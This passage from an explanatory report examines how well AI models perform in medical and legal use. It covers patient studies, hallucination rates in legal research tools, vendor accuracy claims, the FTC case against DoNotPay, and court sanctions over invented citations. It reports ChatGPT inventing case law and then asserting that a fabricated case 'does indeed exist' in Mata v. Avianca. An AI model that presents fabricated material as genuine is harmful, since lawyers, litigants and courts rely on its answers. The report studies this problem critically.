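In the most alarming case, two people given the scenario of bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The messages were very similar, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency, but the model did respond to the detail that mattered. Still, it should have asked the first person whether the headache was sudden, and the symptoms that person described should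 have been enough for it to recommend urgent care.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above 60%. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the same model for the same condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

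Simulating patients, a cheaper alternative to human testing, did not work either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results didn't indicate which scenarios people would find difficult. A model playing a patient probably describes the symptoms in an orderly way and follows the advice it gets, which participants failed to do.

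### How far the Oxford result reaches

The participants weren't ill, but received £2.25 each to imagine having symptoms from a written description. A person in real pain might describe it better or try harder, though fear could also make them do worse. The control group was also imagining symptoms, so this limitation weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between groups.

A better objection is that the study's clearest result is about naming conditions. Someone with a bad headache needs to know whether to go to the hospital, and can leave the name to the doctors there. On that decision, there was no measurable difference between people who used models and the control group. The Oxford team's summary, also titled *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), states that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is right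 for naming the condition, but not for deciding what to do.

Even when given the whole scenario, the three models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so a perfect conversation would still have left many patients with bad advice. Llama 3 did well on the exam-like part of the task, naming a relevant condition in 99% of cases, but it recommended the right action in only 49%.

All three models are now out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would just grow. Based on their figures, if a new model named a relevant condition in every conversation and people still used only half of its good suggestions, about 50% of them would name one, barely more than in the control group. To do much better, a model would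 have to change what people do with its answers, for example by asking the questions a doctor would ask and then giving one clear recommendation. Current models may well do this better than GPT-4o did, but exam scores can't show whether they do.

### Newer models and more realistic tests

A study of more recent models found a similar difference in results between finished and unfinished cases. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* describes how researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses, Mass General Brigham study* explains that the models received each case in stages, as a doctor would, and that medical students scored their answers against the manual.

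Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. The models did consistently worse at earlier stages, such as listing possible diagnoses before test results were in. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, concluded that off-the-shelf models were "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". The study, published in April 2026, tested models from 2025, some of which their makers have since replaced. The manual is also public, so the models may have already seen some of the cases, which would inflate their accuracy on final diagnoses.

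Other results favor the models. Fierce Healthcare's article on OpenEvidence describes a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Such cases are unusual almost by definition, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would diagnose common complaints such as sore throats and back pain. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only recall textbook answers.

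Doctors may also get more out of a model than patients do, because they know which facts to give it and can judge its answers. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), a randomized study by Google, a model helped general clinicians draw up lists of possible diagnoses. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone, so doctors also seem to fail to use good suggestions.

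Developers have also built tests closer to practice than a licensing exam. Bedi told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that the Stanford team had released 35 benchmarks based on real healthcare tasks, which 30 clinicians had checked. Most models struggled with administrative work and clinical decision support, which multiple-choice exams don't cover well.

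OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, comes closest to what patients do with a chatbot. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and a grading model marks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. A reply can earn credit for asking about a missing symptom, which would have helped the person with the gallstones scenario. But OpenAI fixed the conversations in advance, so no patient answers the question or decides, after reading the reply, whether to call an ambulance. HealthBench can therefore measure, at least in part, the first of the two losses in the Oxford study, but not the second and larger one.

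Repeating the Oxford study with current models would be fairly cheap, since paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each comes to less than £3,000. Bean and colleagues have put their data and scenarios online, but the scenarios may now be in newer models' training data, so doctors would have to write ten new ones.

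## Accuracy claims for legal AI products and how they were tested

Law firms usually buy products built around a language model, and the makers may promise much more than an exam pass. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research databases, advertised their AI tools as avoiding hallucinations. A Stanford-led team then found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers. The startup Descrybe has since announced a perfect score on 200 bar exam questions. DoNotPay sold the public a "robot lawyer" but, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

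### "Hallucination-free" research tools

The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a lawyer types a question, the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them, along with the question, to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. For example, if a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the software can retrieve the case so that the model can take the date from the text instead of relying on its training.

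Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) ought to reduce invented cases, and companies advertised that it did. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected some of the companies' claims. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The researchers found no clear published evidence for any of these claims.

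"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested vendors' accuracy claims with 202 questions. The questions were registered publicly before the tools were tested, so that none could be dropped because the tools answered it correctly.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General legal research | 80 | Points of doctrine, what a court held, practice bar exam questions |
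| Law that varies by place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for support for the idea that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case |

Twenty of the questions came word for word from a bar exam preparation course. Magesh and colleagues graded the whole written answer to each, so a tool could reach the right conclusion and still fail because of something else it wrote.

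The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. For example, a tool might correctly answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. That answer would count as hallucinated even though the statement is true and the case is real. A response was incomplete if it was correct but cited no source, or if the tool declined to answer. It was accurate only if it was both correct and properly sourced.

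| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others and removes the advantage a tool gets from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it gave so few usable answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But the direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

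Many of the errors would be hard to notice. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law and cited the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it returned a real case decided by another judge. The links in such answers work, so a lawyer has to read the case to find the mistake.

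RAG doesn't prevent hallucinations because the search can find the wrong documents and the model can misread the right ones. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Westlaw's search did better, but reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, Westlaw presented a defendant's statement as the court's own view.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's while keeping its own rate of errors per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, instead of 21%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

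### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. But it quoted the executive's "nearly zero" remark against the company, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the remark was about AI-Assisted Research. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. It searches only Practical Law, a collection of guides and articles by the company's lawyers.

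That criticism was fair, and it explains most of the tool's 62% incomplete answers. But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, and granted it only after the first results were out. When they ran the same questions on it in late May, it hallucinated about twice as often as the tool they had tested first. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported the new result within weeks of the first. The headline rates were unchanged when the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies published the work by Magesh and colleagues in 2025.

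Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with Stanford's 42%. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote in a company post that two lawyers had graded the answer to each of hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford test included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

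Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult, and they state that their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. Their 42% figure also counts refusals and missing citations as failures. It is fairer to compare their 33% hallucination rate with the roughly 10% of answers that failed Thomson Reuters' own test. Odd questions can't explain the whole difference, because the tools were most accurate on the strangest ones, those with false premises, and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers research.

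Even if 90% is the better estimate, one inaccurate answer in ten is far from "nearly zero", unless "hallucination" means only an invented case. Thomson Reuters' executives had used the word in both a narrow and a broad sense. But the product's home page carried a warning that answers could be inaccurate and that lawyers should do further research, so customers had better information than the executive's remark suggests.

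LexisNexis used the first version of the study to advertise Lexis+ AI. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company claimed that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That is true of the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was only about one and a half times as accurate as Westlaw's tool. The company also explained that its promise "is not perfection", but covers linked citations. One sentence in the post matches an advertising claim that Magesh and colleagues quoted, except that "authority-backed" replaces "hallucination-free".

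LexisNexis counts a citation as free of hallucination if its link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free linked legal citations" carefully can work out that LexisNexis is promising nothing about the answer itself. But many buyers will have read the phrase as a promise of accuracy, and it is hard to see another reason for the wording.

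Thomson Reuters has since changed its view of which errors matter. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed calling all wrong results "errors", since many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Dahn rated the risk from a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as low, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), also writing for the company, said that attaching a claim to a real case that doesn't support it "can be more dangerous" than inventing one. The Stanford team had argued something similar in 2024. Dahn's rating assumes that the lawyer always reads the case, and Dahn did write that lawyers would need to check every answer even with a 1% error rate.

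Alexander also reports a new test in which experienced attorneys reviewed the current version of CoCounsel on 50 assignments that would take a lawyer about six hours on average, such as analyzing an antitrust complaint and writing a memo to the client. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and the reviewers thought its work was stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. These assignments are far more realistic than a bar exam. However, Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, and Alexander doesn't report how many of the 50 memos contained a serious error, which a firm would need to know before relying on one.

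### The Vals reports

Vals AI, the testing company that runs the LegalBench leaderboard, has run the main outside comparisons of legal products since the Stanford study. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents and marking up contracts. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the tools were CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver (from the startup Vecflow), and that an automated system graded their answers with the tools' identities hidden.

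Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that CoCounsel beat a group of lawyers on all four tasks it entered, while Vincent AI beat them on three and Oliver beat them on two. The vendors chose which tasks to enter, and Vincent AI entered more than CoCounsel, so CoCounsel's perfect record doesn't show that it was the better product.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), is closer to the Stanford test. Six large law firms helped write 200 American legal research questions. Vals AI gave them to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymous answers. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%.

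The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT matched the specialist products' average of 80%. The specialist products scored six points higher on their sources. That is a modest advantage for products with a proprietary database, but better sources may be worth paying for if a lawyer has to cite them in court.

The AI products' lead over the lawyers is less impressive than it looks. Lawyers tended to write shorter answers and lost marks for points they left out, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no partner to send weak answers back. One set of figures in the report is also inconsistent. Vals AI states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average,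 and that where the lawyers won, they won by 9. Those margins would put the AI products at least 20 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was between 5 and 9.

A bigger problem is that some major products are missing from the results. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every part of the first study except legal research, and the product was also missing from the legal research results, which Vals AI published separately. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one "big player" had taken part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider also noted the market leaders' absence in the headline of *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

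A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores probably make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vendors also had other reasons to withdraw, such as changes to their products in the three months between testing and publication. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading limits how much that relationship could bias the scores, but it can't correct for the withdrawn products.

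Companies that did not withdraw from the test could advertise their results. Alexi announced that "independent validation" had confirmed its legal accuracy, reliability and compliance readiness. The test measured accuracy but not compliance. Counsel Stack scored higher than Alexi on every criterion, and ChatGPT scored at most four points below any of the specialist legal products.

In 2026, Vals AI's legal tests seem to have concentrated on general models. Claude Fable 5.1 led the company's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions, in October with 75.4%. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures found 23 models better at explaining the law than at referring people to local help, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. OpenAI's Astra for Law, which led a test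 of full legal assignments in December, is one of the few products for lawyers with a recent independent score. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have released new tools since spring 2024, so the Stanford rates no longer describe what they sell, and no comparable outside test has replaced Stanford's.

### Descrybe's 200 out of 200

Descrybe, a legal research startup, cited a bar exam score when it launched DescrybeLM in March 2026. Its press release (Descrybe, 2026) compares DescrybeLM with three general-purpose models on 200 multiple-choice questions.

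| System | Correct out of 200 | Score for reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DescrybeLM | 200 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 187 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 184 | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 | 89.0% |

One of Descrybe's advisers called its legal reasoning tool "a different category of tool". LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) describes how the tool was tested and lists the limitations that Descrybe acknowledged.

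Descrybe, which built DescrybeLM, ran the whole test and asked each system each question once. The questions came from a practice exam that NCBE sells, so they are genuine and of the right difficulty. But anyone could buy them, and Descrybe can't rule out that some or all were in the training data of any of the four systems, including its own. It did not give DescrybeLM the answer key during the test.

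However, Descrybe had fine-tuned DescrybeLM, but not the other three models, on questions from another NCBE product. This is legitimate preparation, but it complicates the comparison. Training a model on some test questions can improve its results on the whole family, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with reasoning puzzles. The company attributes the result to its collection of over 100 million legal records, but the fine-tuning could account for part of it.

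Luck is a poor explanation for the gap. DescrybeLM was right on all 13 questions that GPT-5.2 missed. If each had been equally likely to be the one that was right whenever they differed, the chance of DescrybeLM being right all 13 times would have been 1 in 8,192.

A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty about DescrybeLM's true error rate. If it has a probability e of getting any one question wrong, and the questions are independent, its chance of getting all 200 right is (1 − e)²⁰⁰. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the solution of

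(1 − e)²⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 1.5%. With 95% confidence, then, DescrybeLM gets no more than about 3 questions wrong in every 200 of this kind. (A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of questions.)

The limit is higher if the assumptions fail. If DescrybeLM had memorized half of the questions, only the other 100 would count as evidence, and the limit would double to about 3%. Questions on the same doctrine also aren't fully independent, because a system that applies the doctrine incorrectly on one will tend to do so on the others. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of work, such as drafting a brief or finding a particular state's law, which Descrybe did not test.

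Descrybe's main argument is about how the general models failed. It classed 49 of their 52 wrong answers as "confidently wrong", meaning assertive and well written, with no sign of doubt. Such answers are a danger for lawyers, but DescrybeLM made no mistakes in the test, so the test gives no evidence of whether its mistakes would be easier to spot. The evidence on tone is also confusing, because GPT-5.2 received no flags for overconfidence even though at least 10 of its 13 wrong answers must have been among the 49.

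The company also warns that checking one general model against another is unreliable, but judging by its own figures, the method seems to work rather well. All three models were right on 160 of the 200 questions and all three were wrong on only one. A lawyer who looked into every question on which they disagreed would have had to check about 40, and would have missed at most one shared error. As Descrybe points out, disagreement doesn't show which model is right, but it does show which questions to check.

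GPT-5.2 graded the reasoning. Descrybe took sensible precautions, such as having a human expert set the criteria in advance and removing the systems' names from the answers. Even so, the reasoning scores are less certain than the counts of right answers, which anyone can check against a key. GPT-5.2 marked down 27 of DescrybeLM's 200 correct answers, mostly for incomplete discussion of the wrong options or for using a different but defensible legal rule.

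Descrybe published its method, prompt, grading criteria and a log of scores for all 800 answers, which is more than LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters did for their claims. It also invited others to repeat the test, but nobody outside the company had done so at launch, and LawNext's editor had not found time to try the product. An exact repeat would help check the count, but a better test would use new questions, to avoid contamination, and ask each one several times.

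Descrybe's claim is also limited because the company compared its product only with general models, not with Westlaw, Lexis+ AI or other legal tools. The ranking of the general models also depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 missed ten more questions than GPT-5.2 in Descrybe's test, but scored slightly higher on the LegalBench leaderboard from Vals AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so the table is weak evidence about DescrybeLM's lead at the end of 2026.

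### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold a subscription to people who had no lawyer. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said would challenge speeding tickets, draft "ironclad" demand letters and write complaints for small claims court. In September 2024 the FTC, which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company.

According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also alleged, in a complaint quoted by Techdirt, that the company had not trained its technology on a comprehensive and current body of law, and that its employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced.

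DoNotPay also advertised that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address, and that this could save the owner hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes this claim as false, and adds that DoNotPay had advertised features to general members that their subscriptions didn't include.

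DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. No court decided whether they were true. All five FTC commissioners approved the final order in January 2025. Under the order, DoNotPay may advertise that a service works like a lawyer or any other professional only if the claim is not misleading and the company has reliable evidence for it.

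The FTC objected that DoNotPay had no evidence that its legal documents were good. This complaint did not depend on measuring their quality, whereas the Stanford study compared the companies' claims with measured results. Some of DoNotPay's letters may have worked well, but the company had no basis for telling customers that they were as good as a lawyer's.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, submitted a comment asking the FTC to require audits before and after the release of DoNotPay's services. The FTC (2025) declined because the order already requires the company to have evidence before it makes a claim. That evidence must meet the accepted standards of the relevant field in amount and quality, and the company must consider all the relevant evidence, including any that is unfavorable. DoNotPay can therefore sell an untested service only if it doesn't advertise it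 as performing like a professional.

### When a true exam score can mislead

The order against DoNotPay applies a general rule of American advertising law that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence the company needs depends on factors such as the kind of product, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement refers to a specific level of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least that much proof.

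The rule covers implied claims as well as express ones. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves on reasonable members of its audience, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every word is true. It can also be deceptive if it leaves out a fact that would have changed how people understood the rest. The misleading part has to matter to the customer's decision.

The express claim in "our model passed the bar exam" is well supported for GPT-4, but what the statement implies depends on who reads it. A lawyer knows that new graduates pass the exam and would not hand someone a case on that basis alone. A tenant facing eviction may never have thought about what the exam tests. In ordinary speech, a person who has "passed the bar" is a lawyer, so the tenant could reasonably conclude that the product can do a lawyer's job. The company would then need evidence about that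 job, such as lawyers' reviews of the product's advice to tenants, and not just an exam score.

The claim "top 10% of test takers" is more clearly objectionable, even when the readers are lawyers, because it omits that the comparison is with February candidates. A company claiming that a bar exam pass "proves reliability" would need separate evidence of reliability.

Descrybe's claim to have answered 200 questions correctly has a reasonable basis, since it ran the test and published the scores. Its adviser's claim of a "different category of tool" would need more support if customers took it to mean better legal work in general. Thomson Reuters would have difficulty defending its claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations with an internal accuracy rate of 90%, unless it could show that its customers understood "hallucination" in the narrow sense.

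A misleading headline can still mislead readers when there is a warning elsewhere on the page. Qualifications help most when they are prominent and explain the claim itself. For example, readers can't tell from OpenAI's general warning about GPT-4's reliability which candidates the percentile refers to.

The FTC continued to bring cases over exaggerated AI claims after its leadership changed in January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair that month, had voted for the DoNotPay order. In April 2025, the agency accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. But the agency became more lenient about tools that customers might misuse. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Workado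 case is more relevant to exam claims because it involved an advertised score that did not hold for the ordinary text customers would want to check.

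## What lawyers, litigants and students came to expect

By late November 2026, a French researcher had found 2,334 court cases in which somebody relied on legal material that an AI tool had made up. People clearly over-rely on these tools, but there is much less evidence about what they believed about them, and hardly any that they relied on them because of an exam score that a company had advertised.

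A lawyer who knows that models invent cases may still file an unchecked brief when a deadline is close, so people can over-rely on a model without having an inflated belief in it. Someone who has never heard of the bar exam may think far too highly of ChatGPT because it once helped with a parking fine. People can also rely on a model too little. In the Oxford patient study, about half of the models' good suggestions were missing from the participants' final answers.

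### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had bruised his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

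According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, but in state courts, and did not know this area of federal law. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and the cheaper service it used gave him only limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used.

He first asked the chatbot to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it gave a general discussion that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and according to Castel, the chatbot made them up.

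Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed that the research was sound. LoDuca, one of the two lawyers whom Castel punished, had therefore relied on his colleague rather than on ChatGPT.

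Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the two lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a woman's suit over the death of George Varghese and turns into a suit by Anish Varghese over an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another excerpt cites itself as precedent.

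Schwartz testified that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He had heard of it from press reports and his family. He could not find the full text of *Varghese*, but supposed that ChatGPT had got the case from somewhere and that it was perhaps unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the judge. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the reply was that the case "does indeed exist".

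Castel did not believe all of this. Schwartz claimed that until early May he couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases, but by then he had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court couldn't find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself. LoDuca had told the court that he needed more time because he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. According to LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023), he also made them notify their client and every judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

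OpenAI's bar exam claim can't explain the brief, because Schwartz and LoDuca filed it 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Schwartz used a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, and Bommarito and Katz had reported that this model failed in the one published test of it on bar questions. The press reports he saw may have included January's headlines about the medical licensing exam, but Castel's account of his explanation doesn't mention exams.

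Schwartz's mistake also differs from the one an exam score would most naturally encourage. He thought of ChatGPT as a search engine. A search engine may return a useless case, but the case will exist, so on that view there was no need to check whether ChatGPT's cases were real. Someone who hears that a program passed the bar might instead think of it as a bright new graduate, and experienced lawyers check what new graduates write.

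By that summer lawyers knew of the exam claim. The law firm Proskauer opened its note on Castel's order by granting that ChatGPT "may be smart enough to pass the bar exam", but advised clients not to rely on it. Its lawyers had evidently heard the claim and accepted it, though they attributed it to the wrong program.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, noticed in April 2025 that there was little data on invented citations and started collecting court decisions that mention them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 as of November 23, 2026. To be included, a decision must find or imply that someone relied on false AI-generated material, usually a citation. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he makes a judgment call to include some decisions where nobody confirmed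 that AI was involved.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lawyers therefore account for roughly a third of the cases worldwide. Their share is somewhat higher in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, which counted the American entries in a copy of the database it downloaded on October 12.

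| Who relied on the material | US entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without a lawyer | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses | about 20 | 1% |

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives nearly the same split for June, about 60 to 40, when the American total was 1,058.

Entries for American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The sharp rise came two years after the publicity about GPT-4's bar exam score was at its heaviest, in 2023, which suggests that the score was not a main cause. Wider use of AI tools and judges having learned what to look for seem better explanations. The date Charlotin began collecting cases may also matter, since older decisions are harder to find.

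The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, or about 200 if scaled up to a full quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but he finds many cases through referrals and searches, so the count for the most recent weeks is probably incomplete. Judges also rule some time after a lawyer files, so a fall in decisions this autumn would reflect briefs from earlier in the year.

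Invented cases can become less common without errors falling overall. Hicks describes mistakes that a court is less likely to notice, such as a real case cited for a point it doesn't make, a ruling that a higher court has set aside, or a concession the client didn't need to make. A clerk can catch an invented case because a search for its citation returns nothing, but that check doesn't catch these mistakes.

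Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but the database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers record a professional sanction, and many of the rest are warnings.

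The database also doesn't record what filers believed about AI tools, which matters a great deal for people without lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the cases for Stanford Law School, is not surprised that they depend on free or cheap AI tools in a country where most people can't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tenant with a hearing on Monday may think ChatGPT is mediocre and use it anyway, because the alternative is to write the document alone. DoNotPay sold its "robot lawyer" to people in much the same position.

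Young lawyers seem to have adopted AI faster than they came to trust it. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. In another survey she cites, many law students worried about relying on it.

### A sanction from 2026 and the profession's rules

On April 3, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from *United States v. Farris* without pay for the work already done and referred the matter to the bar. Charlotin's entry for the case lists the lawyer's faults as one invented piece of legal commentary and two false quotations from court decisions.

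The lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters tool that Casetext had once advertised with GPT-4's bar exam score. The connection appears to be a coincidence, since a lawyer in 2026 is more likely to have trusted the Westlaw name than a three-year-old exam result. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

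Vaquill's count suggests that *Farris* is not an isolated case. Only 117 of the entries for American lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Banning ChatGPT and buying a specialist product would therefore not eliminate the problem for a firm. But these figures don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each.

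American lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports its legal claims. Castel applied this rule to Schwartz and LoDuca but saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool.

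The American Bar Association (ABA) added specific guidance on AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on July 30, 2024. The ABA can't discipline lawyers, but states base their conduct rules largely on its model rules. Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI* explains that lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the AI they use, which they can acquire themselves or get from someone with the expertise, and that they must keep it up to date. Lawyers who manage firms must set clear policies on generative AI. The ABA's committee also speculated that lawyers might one day be obliged to use it.

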